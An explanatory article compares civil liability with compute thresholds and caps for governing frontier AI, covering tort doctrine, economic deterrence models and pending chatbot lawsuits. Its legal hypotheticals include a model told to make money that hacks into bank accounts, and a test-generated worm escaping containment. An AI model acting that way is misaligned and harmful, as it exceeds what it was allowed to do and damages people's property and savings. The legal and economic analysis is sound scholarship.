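# Liability for AI developers and deployers as a governance tool, compared with compute thresholds

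## What liability and compute thresholds are, and the problem they address

Civil liability and compute thresholds are two legal tools for controlling the risks of powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Civil liability lets people harmed by an AI system sue the company behind it for money. Under a compute threshold, a company that uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model takes on legal duties, such as testing the model or reporting on it. A stricter measure, the compute cap, forbids training beyond a set amount. Legislatures can adopt any of these measures alone or together.

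A developer trains an AI model, and a deployer puts one to use in a product or as an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as sending emails or running code). Some statutes call the deployer an "operator". One company often does both, as when OpenAI runs ChatGPT on models it trained. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which statutes define by compute, cost or capability.

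### The problem

A developer that releases a model before its rivals gains customers and revenue. If the model helps criminals write computer worms, most of the damage falls on the owners of the infected machines, few of whom will have bought anything from the developer. The developer therefore bears the full cost of delaying a release for another two months of testing, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Its managers will tend to test too little, even if nobody at the company is reckless.

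External harm, which economists call a negative externality, is harm to people other than the party that causes it and that party's customers. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil treats it as the core policy problem of frontier AI, because developers create risks that they do not bear themselves, some as severe as helping terrorists who want a bioweapon.

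Companies face some market pressure to avoid harming their own customers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that users who get hurt can switch to a competitor, demand compensation or stop using AI systems. This pressure is imperfect, since users may not notice the harm or may find switching expensive. People who aren't customers, such as a stranger whose identity an AI agent has stolen, can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

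Companies also spend too little on safety for reasons other than external harm. Rivals can use one company's safety research without paying for it, so each company does less of it than would be good for all of them, and a race to be first may push everyone to hurry. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) worry that, under competitive pressure, one company's careless practices would weaken the others' incentives to take care. AI models also bring benefits that their developers cannot charge for, so a company that pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit might hold back something useful. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly and leaving liability for the harm unchanged.

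### How a civil claim works

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case, though legislatures can change it by statute. The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the person or company being sued is the defendant.

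The usual claim is for negligence, and the plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate these elements with an imagined case. Researchers at an AI company, while assessing a new model, prompt it to create a sophisticated computer worm. The worm gets through a hole in the company's containment measures and spreads to millions of machines. Suppose it ruins a dental clinic's computers, and the clinic sues.

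Duty is usually easy to establish. Everyone has a general legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and the company owes that duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The duty is narrower for other kinds of injury. If the clinic had lost only revenue, with its computers intact, a court would have been less willing to hear the claim.

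Breach means that the company fell short of reasonable care. The clinic would point to the hole in the containment. If the company had also violated a statute meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court would often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The court would also give considerable weight to any failure to follow the industry's own safety standards.

To prove causation, the clinic must show that its computers would have survived but for the breach, and that the link between the breach and the damage is direct enough to justify holding the company responsible. This second requirement, called proximate cause, normally excludes injuries that nobody could have foreseen. Causation may well be the hardest element to prove where AI is involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim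 may never find out that AI played a part, let alone whose system it was.

Finally, loss means an injury that the law recognises, such as ruined computers. Election interference or a general decline in the quality of public information, however serious, usually does not cause an injury that one person can sue over. Plaintiffs and defendants settle the great majority of viable claims before judgment.

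### Standards of liability and kinds of damages

Under negligence law, a defendant must pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. A developer might be negligent if it released a model without checking whether the model could write malware, and a criminal then used it to write some. Courts tend to judge reasonable care narrowly. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this to a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. He expects courts to ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have trained the model at all.

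Strict liability makes the defendant pay whether or not it took reasonable care. The usual examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Under a strict rule for AI, a developer might run every test known to the field and still owe account holders their losses if its model hacked into their bank accounts after a user told it to make money. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation and loss, but not a lack of care. However, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

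Products liability covers harm from defective products. The plaintiff generally has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. For example, a family might sue the seller of a household robot after a gas explosion because the robot was sold with a model that mistakes a gas alarm for a doorbell. The Congressional Research Service classifies products liability as strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it is more accurately described as a mix of strict rules and rules close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state. Their description is safer for someone drafting a bill, because a bill that only applies "products liability" to AI leaves open how strict the liability will be. It is also unclear whether an AI model is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly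 resolved whether software counts as a product or a service.

A plaintiff who wins can recover compensatory damages, which cover the loss. The dental clinic would get the price of new computers. A court may add punitive damages, which go beyond the loss and serve to punish or deter, but existing doctrine reserves them for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct. A jury might well award them if the company's researchers had watched two earlier worms escape and carried on without repairing the containment. A company that was merely careless would not normally have to pay them.

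### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), which is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, or FLOPS, the number of operations per second. FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or a computing cluster. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the reading on the speedometer. Regulatory proposals use both units. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the examples of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a model. A cluster that sustained 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours.

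Measures of total training compute differ in which stages they include. Estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a broad body of data. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Training compute excludes inference compute, the operations a model performs when it answers a request, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no existing threshold regime that imposes a duty based on inference compute.

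Lawmakers care about this number because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is a proxy for risk, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns against using it alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people later use a model. The report concludes that compute thresholds may work best as an easy first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look.

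### Thresholds, caps and liability

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties such as reporting or testing apply. A company may lawfully cross the threshold, but it must then fulfill those duties. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier models it covers, and its duties include publishing transparency reports and reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Legislators can also combine compute with another measure. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, used a definition that required both a large amount of compute and a training cost above $100 million.

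A compute cap is an amount of compute that nobody may exceed, either at all or without a licence. A training run that breaches the cap is an offence, however carefully the company conducts it. The same figure can serve as a threshold or a cap, and its name doesn't reliably show which. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as an "initial ceiling", but a developer who crosses it faces closer scrutiny, which makes it a threshold. Readers can tell which one a bill sets by checking whether developers above the figure "must report" or "may not train".

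Thresholds and caps are *ex ante* rules, which bind a company before any harm occurs. Liability is *ex post*, meaning that the company pays for harm after it has happened. Fines can look like liability, but a company may have to pay one for ignoring a reporting duty even if nobody gets hurt, whereas it owes damages only when somebody has been hurt. Although damages come after the harm, the prospect of paying them may change a company's behaviour much earlier. Weil stresses that the expectation of liability, more than the awards themselves, has to shape a company's decisions.

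Some invented clauses make the differences concrete.

| Instrument | Possible wording | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Liability rule | A developer shall pay for physical harm that its model causes, whether or not it took reasonable care. | Harm to someone |
| Compute threshold | A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP shall test it and report the results. | A large training run |
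| Compute cap | No one shall train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without a licence. | A larger training run, which is itself the violation |
| Threshold inside a liability rule | A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP shall pay for physical harm that the model causes, whether or not it took reasonable care. | Harm to someone, from a model above the threshold |

A threshold determines who has an obligation, and that obligation can be strict liability as well as a reporting requirement. Under the clause in the bottom row, a university laboratory with a small model would remain subject to ordinary negligence, while the largest developers would face strict liability.

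Liability and compute thresholds also interact without any such clause. If a developer skips a test that a threshold law requires, a later plaintiff can use the omission as evidence of negligence. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* raises the possibility that a court might even treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer could have foreseen serious harm. In SB 53, the legislature found that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Scholars disagree about which instrument to rely on more. Weil wants liability to be the main instrument, with other measures filling its gaps, whereas van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to choose, and would give tort law a supporting role.

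### The choices in order

Anyone drafting a law with these tools should first ask whether liability would change a company's behaviour, which a formal model of the company's incentives can help answer. It may not if the company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court would award and so is not fully deterred by them. The drafter then needs to know what developers and deployers already owe under existing law, because a new statute matters only where it departs from that law. After that, the drafter must choose between negligence and strict liability, and decide how to divide damages among developer, deployer and user when all of them contributed to the harm.

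Liability law needs separate provisions for catastrophes, since no company could pay for the damage. A legislature might let courts charge a company for catastrophic risk after a near miss, meaning a limited harm that the company can pay for and that shows its system could have caused a catastrophe. The legislature might also require developers to carry insurance, and would then have to decide whether to limit their liability in return.

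The drafter of a compute threshold law has to decide where to set the threshold, which duties to attach to it, and whether to impose a hard limit as well. The drafter also has to decide how the threshold and liability rules will work together. A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions, so it can turn compliance with a threshold law into a defence in court. Preemption is when federal law displaces state law, and it can remove a state's liability rule or its threshold altogether. It makes sense to settle these choices before comparing how the instruments handle the same cases, because strict liability with compulsory insurance and a safe harbour is a very different law from strict liability alone.

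## How to tell whether liability will change a company's behaviour

The effect of liability on a company's behaviour depends on how large the harm would be, how much the company could pay, and how likely victims are to sue successfully. Economists who study accidents combine these factors in a simple model, which a drafter can apply to one precaution at a time.

### The standard model

Call the company's level of care x. For a developer, more care might mean longer testing or better protection against theft of the model. Care costs c(x), which rises with x. An accident that does harm H happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

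c(x) + p(x)H

Society is best off when the total of spending on care and expected harm is as low as possible, so companies should increase care until one more dollar spent on it prevents only one more dollar of expected harm. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, calls this the efficient level of care. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), he notes that economists' proofs that companies will choose this level hold only under ideal conditions, with rational, well-informed companies and courts that work as intended.

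Now suppose the company is strictly liable and has assets A. A court can order it to pay H, but the victims can't collect more than A. The company therefore minimises

c(x) + p(x)·min(H, A)

where min(H, A) means whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. If the company can pay for everything, this is the same as society's total, and the company will choose the level of care that society wants. If it can't, it treats every harm larger than A as though it were only as large as A. This is the judgment-proof problem.

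Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer could spend $300 million on securing its model and cut the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so society would save $500 million by spending $300 million. But if the developer has only $20 billion in assets, it can't pay more than that, so the precaution would cut its expected payments only from $200 million to $100 million. It would be spending $300 million to save $100 million, so it would skip the precaution.

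Strict liability still has some effect on this developer. It would take the same precaution if it cost $80 million, but it neglects precautions that would cost between $100 million and $500 million for the same reduction in risk. It would need more than $60 billion in assets before it would take the $300 million precaution.

To estimate A, a drafter should ask what victims could collect after the accident. A developer's market value beforehand is a poor guide, because it consists largely of hoped-for profits that a catastrophe might wipe out. Insurance adds to what victims can collect, but secured lenders may have first claim on the assets. Pollution cases show how far recoveries can fall short of claims. The US Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion in cleanup costs from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three went bankrupt, and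 *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) reports that the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

### What a negligence rule changes

Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages even if an accident happens. If reasonable care is x*, the company's expected cost is c(x) when x is at least x*, and c(x) + p(x)·min(H, A) when x is lower. Its expected damages drop to zero when it reaches the standard, which can make the last bit of care needed to get there very valuable to it.

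In the example, suppose courts would consider the $300 million precaution part of reasonable care. The developer with $20 billion would then avoid all of its $200 million in expected damages by taking the precaution, instead of only half under strict liability. It would still skip the precaution, because that costs more than it saves, but a developer with $40 billion would now take it.

| Who bears the cost | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with the precaution | Worth taking? |
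|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 billion | $800 million | Yes |
| Strictly liable developer with $20 billion | $200 million | $400 million | No |
| Strictly liable developer with $40 billion | $400 million | $500 million | No |
| Developer with $20 billion, under negligence, if courts require the precaution | $200 million | $300 million | No |
| Developer with $40 billion, under negligence, if courts require the precaution | $400 million | $300 million | Yes |
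| Any developer under negligence, if courts do not require the precaution | $0 | $300 million | No |

So negligence can change a company's behaviour even when the company is too poor for strict liability to do so. In this example, the company needs $30 billion in assets under negligence, rather than $60 billion under strict liability. But this is true only if courts know about the precaution and demand it. Courts that look only for the industry's standard tests may miss it. The bottom row of the table then applies, and the developer's wealth makes no difference.

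A negligence rule also leaves other people to bear some of the harm. Even after the developer takes the precaution, there is a 0.5% chance of a $100 billion harm, or an expected harm of $500 million. The developer would not have to pay for that harm, so it has little reason to ask whether the model was worth building.

### Shavell's four considerations

In the model so far, victims always sue successfully and the company knows the risks. The legal economist Steven Shavell relaxed both assumptions to compare liability with direct regulation. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations: whether private parties or a public authority know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to administer.

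A frontier developer usually knows far more than a regulator about its own model. It has the test results and the records of how customers use the product, and it may know of unreported accidents. This favours liability, because a company facing damages can use what it knows to choose the cheapest effective precaution, while a regulator might require the wrong one. However, a government that tracks terrorist groups may have a better idea than the developer of who would use a model to build a weapon.

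Whether a developer can pay depends on the size of the harm. A large developer could compensate a family if its household robot burned down their house, but it could not compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. A small deployer might be unable to pay for much smaller harms. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) discusses start-ups that sell automated legal advice. Such a company can cheaply serve thousands of users, but if its system makes the same mistake for many of them, its assets might cover only a small part of their losses.

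Liability deters even a rich company less when the company may escape being sued. Suppose the developer in the example has $150 billion, more than enough to pay for the whole harm, but victims could trace the harm to its model only half the time. The $300 million precaution would then save it $250 million in expected damages instead of $500 million, so it would skip the precaution. This problem is serious for criminal misuse, which victims may be unable to trace to a model, but less serious when an agent deletes a customer's files and leaves a log. Some victims will not sue even when they know whom to blame, because a lawsuit would cost more than they each lost.

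Liability costs less to administer than regulation when many companies could cause harm but few of them will, because a regulator has to supervise all of them, while courts only get involved after somebody is hurt. A country might have thousands of businesses using AI agents to answer customers, and inspecting each one would be expensive. But there are few frontier developers, so a regulator could supervise them all. Lawsuits about AI may also be unusually expensive. Amir and colleagues point out that proving fault and causation takes technical expertise and costly access to the company's records, so many individual claims wouldn't be worth bringing.

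In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) concludes that liability suits the activities tort law typically covers, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. A frontier developer does both. If its customer-service agent promises a refund the company doesn't offer, liability is probably enough. If its model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer may be unable to pay for the harm and victims may be unable to prove the model contributed, so relying on liability would be risky. The drafter should therefore apply the four considerations to each type of harm separately, because a single verdict on AI companies would be wrong for some harms.

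Shavell also modelled the choice mathematically in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator has imperfect information, and liability falls short because companies might not be sued or might be unable to pay. Neither is always better, and using both is generally an improvement. For instance, a regulator could require every frontier developer to run a basic set of tests. A developer that knows its model is unusually dangerous would still have a reason to run more, to reduce the damages it expects to pay.

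Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) gives another reason for using liability and regulation together. A company subject to negligence law doesn't know exactly how much care a court will demand. It may take too little care in the hope of a lenient court, or too much for fear of falling slightly short. A regulator can correct the first error by setting a minimum standard. That minimum should be lower than it would be without liability, since the threat of damages will push companies above it.

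Frontier developers face large uncertainty because their field has few settled customs for a court to apply. But the advice to set a low minimum makes sense only where liability adds a real incentive. It adds little for a catastrophe whose damages would be many times what the developer could pay, so the regulator would have to set the minimum close to the full level of care it wants.

### A model of AI regulation

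Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have built a model specifically for AI, and have changed the conclusions they draw from it. In the November 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (revised in January 2024), one developer sells an AI system over two periods. Users benefit from the system, but each user also does some harm to everyone else, for example by spreading false information. Nobody knows at first how large the harm is. The developer can release the system to everybody immediately, or let a small group try it and then decide whether to release it to everyone. It also chooses how novel the system is, and more novel systems are more useful but have more uncertain harms.

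Without regulation, the developer considers only the harm it suffers itself, so it releases some systems it should have tested and keeps selling some it should have withdrawn. If a regulator controls testing and release, those two decisions improve, but the developer still builds systems that are too novel because it ignores most of the harm. If the developer must pay for all of the harm, it makes every decision correctly.

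Guerreiro and colleagues then limited the developer's liability in each period to its revenue in that period. The developer became too willing to release a system untested, but once a test had revealed the harm, it made the right decision about whether to keep selling. They therefore recommended combining mandatory testing with liability. This combination gives the best possible result whenever testing is worthwhile. Otherwise it causes a delay, which they consider minor because the testing phase is short compared with the time people will use the system.

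By May 2026, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles were recommending mandatory testing followed by regulatory approval. In the current version of their paper (2026), which is not peer reviewed, they find that this policy achieves the social optimum, while liability fails if developers are too optimistic or if their liability is limited. The assumptions have changed since the earlier version, and a drafter who accepts the old ones should probably still prefer the old advice.

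In the standard model, the company uses the true probability of an accident. The main change to that model is that developers may think their systems are safer than society does. Suppose the solvent developer in the example believes the risk is 0.1%, and that the $300 million precaution would halve it. It expects the precaution to save only $50 million, so it skips it even though it would have to pay for the whole harm. A developer that is certain its system is harmless would ignore liability completely. Trout thinks overconfidence is common in the frontier AI industry, which is young and has many venture-backed start-ups.

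The regulator could charge a fee in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But the ideal fee also depends on how optimistic the developer is, and the regulator can't observe that. If it asked, developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less. Limits on testing and release avoid this problem because the regulator can set them without knowing what the developer believes.

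In the earlier version, testing revealed the harm perfectly. If some uncertainty remains, limited liability is a problem even after testing. Suppose a system would earn its developer $10 billion, and after testing there is still a 10% chance that it will do $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, so society would be better off without the system. But if the developer can lose no more than its $10 billion in revenue, its expected liability is only $1 billion, and it will want to release the system. With a perfect test, the developer would know whether the harm was coming, and if it was, releasing the system would bring no profit. The argument for combining testing with limited liability therefore depends on having good tests, and tests for rare catastrophes are unlikely to be good enough.

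The current version also starts with a system that the developer has already designed. In the earlier version, approval failed because the developer could choose how novel a system to build, and it chose badly. Approval looks much better without that choice, but a real developer makes it long before asking a regulator for approval. The result therefore doesn't show that approval at release would stop companies from building systems that are too risky.

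Guerreiro and colleagues think liability works well if developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce the damages. Regulatory approval becomes more attractive as developers and regulators disagree more, or as it gets harder to measure the harm and link it to a particular model.

The model leaves out several things that matter for frontier AI. It has only one developer, so there is no race to release first. Guerreiro and colleagues also evaluate every policy using the regulator's beliefs about risk, so if an overly fearful regulator blocks a useful system, that counts as a success. They mention that companies might capture the regulator and that compliance could be costly, but neither possibility affects their result.

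The model also doesn't fit every kind of release. Its main version assumes that a developer can withdraw its system in the second period and that the harm then stops. This is reasonable for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but not for an AI system that anybody can download or that somebody has stolen. If a release is irreversible, a trial on a few users can't inform a later decision to withdraw, so the regulator should allow or forbid the release based on the expected harm.

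A company may also test cautiously without any legal duty. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which announced a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. In their analysis, an unregulated developer also runs such trials when it expects to bear enough of the harm itself. A cautious release therefore doesn't prove that liability is working, since the company may have been protecting its own interests.

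### Evidence from other industries

The judgment-proof problem predicts that a company will take less care if the law protects more of its assets. Akey and Appel tested this on American factories, many of which belong to a subsidiary, a separate company owned by a parent company. Under the federal Superfund law of 1980, polluters must pay to clean up toxic sites. If the subsidiary can't afford it, the government may try to make the parent pay.

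Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company could be liable for its subsidiary. In some regions, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the ability to. Elsewhere, courts required something closer to fraud or abuse of the corporate form. In 1998, the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* imposed a narrow rule nationwide. Parents in the first group of regions gained protection, while little changed for the others, so Akey and Appel could compare the two groups before and after the decision.

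Akey and Appel used data from 1994 to 2003 on 6,953 parent companies, which had 2.8 plants each on average. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, across the two groups of regions. In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by about 5–9% relative to the others. These plants also took 15–17% fewer measures to reduce pollution from their production processes, such as modifying equipment. Production and employment did not change significantly, so the extra pollution seems to have come from taking less care rather than making more goods.

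The details also fit the theory. The increase in pollution came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, and from parent companies that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. It was also larger where executives' pay rewarded them for taking risks.

This is good evidence that limits on liability reduce care, but we can't infer much about AI from the 5–9% figure. A factory pollutes every year, and inspectors can find the pollution in the ground under a known site. A company deciding how carefully to guard against a once-in-a-century accident may respond much less to liability, or not at all. But *Bestfoods* was a fairly small change. It affected only cleanup costs that the subsidiary couldn't pay, and the factories remained subject to other rules on toxic waste. Removing liability altogether might have had a larger effect.

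The warning about subsidiaries does carry over. An AI company might put its riskiest agent in a subsidiary with few assets, and victims would then have trouble reaching the parent's money. A drafter should check which company in the group would be the defendant. In another study of industrial pollution, each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions (described by the Strategic Management Society in *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*). This figure may exaggerate the effect of the extra layer, because companies with dirtier factories have more reason to add one.

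Alberini and Austin (2002) compared American states with different liability laws for toxic spills. According to Akey and Appel's summary, they found that strict liability is associated with fewer environmental accidents. Spills resemble AI accidents more than steady pollution does, because they are sudden and unintended. But states choose their own liability rules, and those that choose strict liability may also have stricter inspections, so it's hard to be sure what caused the difference. Chemical companies can also learn from a long record of spills, while AI developers have no such record for catastrophes. Akey and Appel also cite Shapira and Zingales (2017), who argue that companies may pollute even when they know they are legally liable for the harm.

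Liability can also discourage useful products. Around 1990, patients injured by jaw and breast implants began suing the companies that had supplied the polymers used in them, and some large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, and found that implant patenting fell substantially. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall significantly.

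Congress responded in 1998 by protecting the suppliers of implant materials from most lawsuits over implants, while leaving the implant makers liable. A frontier developer is in a similar position to those suppliers. It sells one general-purpose model to many industries, and it might refuse to serve hospitals if medical lawsuits could cost it more than hospitals pay. Deployers building medical tools would then lose out, along with their patients. But fewer implant patents don't necessarily mean that patients were worse off, since some of the missing implants might have been dangerous. Implants also mostly harm the people who use them, so the study can't show whether society would gain or lose from discouraging an AI product that mostly harms strangers.

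## Finding out what developers and deployers already owe

American negligence law already covers AI companies, but its reach depends on how the harm happened. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine three cases. The first, careless development, is the escaped worm that ruined the dental clinic's computers. The second is autonomous misbehaviour, in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. The third is intentional misuse, in which a criminal writes a worm using a model that its developer released without careful tests or reasonable safeguards.

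### The three cases under negligence law

Careless development is the easiest case for the victims, because no criminal was involved and ruined machines are ordinary property damage. The dispute would mostly be about breach, which would depend on what the company knew about its model and how other developers contain similar tests. But the scale of the accident could count against the victims. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. The company might then avoid paying for some of the damage even if it could afford to.

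In the bank account case, a jury would ask whether the company should have foreseen the risk of hacking and guarded against it, so it wouldn't help the company to show that it never intended or predicted the hacking. The bigger obstacle to the victims' claim is that they lost only money. Under the economic loss rule, a defendant generally has no duty in negligence to protect strangers from purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of families out of part of Los Angeles. The California Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover their lost income because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property.

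A court might treat stolen money differently, because a theft has a definite victim, while the effects of a gas leak spread through a local economy. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, as hacking into an account surely does. Until courts accept this, account holders may do better to claim against their bank, since federal law generally requires banks to refund unauthorised electronic transfers that consumers report promptly. The bank would then bear the loss, and the same rule would apply if it sued the developer.

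Breach is also harder to prove here, because nobody may be able to explain why the model turned to hacking or which precaution would have stopped it. Products liability partly addresses this problem through the malfunction doctrine. If a new car's brakes fail on an ordinary drive, a jury may infer that they were defective even if nobody can identify the fault. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar doctrine for negligence, so that people robbed by a model could get their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

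In the misuse case, the criminal is clearly liable but will probably be anonymous or unable to pay, so the victims will want to sue the developer. Courts increasingly let a third party's crime protect a defendant only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have publicly warned about misuse of their models, which makes it hard for them to call it unforeseeable. Still, van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ, as they have over gun manufacturers. Some courts have protected those manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society or difficult to administer.

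The victims must also show that the criminal would have failed without the model, or if the model had had reasonable safeguards. The developer will answer that a rival's model would have helped just as much. That argument gets stronger as more models can give the same help, especially if anyone can download them.

Courts could conceivably go further and apply the rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a city. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care would reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Only a few companies train frontier models, which favours including that activity, but courts rarely extend the category. They also tend not to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. The rule would therefore suit the worm that escapes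 from a laboratory better than a crime committed with a released model.

Deployers have the same general duty to take reasonable care, which covers how they choose, set up and supervise an AI system. They are also responsible for what it tells their customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger had lost only money, but he was a customer relying on the company's own statements, and the law protects such customers more readily than strangers.

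### Why it matters whether software is a product

If an AI model is a product, a jury in a products liability case judges the model itself, rather than the company's behavior as in a negligence case. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California plaintiff who shows that a product's design caused an injury may shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, which then loses unless it can show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could decide many AI cases, because the developer has most of the evidence and may not fully understand its own model.

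A lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, shows how plaintiffs might challenge a model's design. Her parents allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o, offered in ChatGPT, drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point to OpenAI's published rules for its models. Those rules forbid reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice carries less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to set a hard limit and should have set one on prescription advice. Their allegations are unproven, and a ban might also deprive other patients of useful information. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, expects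 courts to weigh an alleged defect against how fixing it would affect the product.

However, courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a products liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. A chatbot's answer looks much like the encyclopedia's text, but a missing age check looks more like a missing safety feature, such as the guard on a saw. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought courts had most often found that software isn't a product unless it is part of a physical one.

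Given this uncertainty, plaintiffs tend to claim both strict products liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, alleges design defects and failure to warn under both.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. Besides the company, Garcia sued its founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology.

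In May 2025, the federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, but Conway was not prepared to treat that output as speech at that early stage. She let the products liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Google also remained a defendant, partly because the supplier of a defective component can be liable for harm the finished product causes. Conway dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

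At this stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a claim. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Other judges may follow Conway's distinction between an app and its ideas, but they don't have to. The distinction is also hard to apply, because if a chatbot encourages a child's despair, a lawyer can describe this as a badly designed safeguard or as a harmful idea.

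### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT in a court filing that Hindustan Times reproduces in *From murders to suicides*. This is a defence about causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, so the Raines will need to show that Adam's death was a foreseeable result of how OpenAI built and ran ChatGPT.

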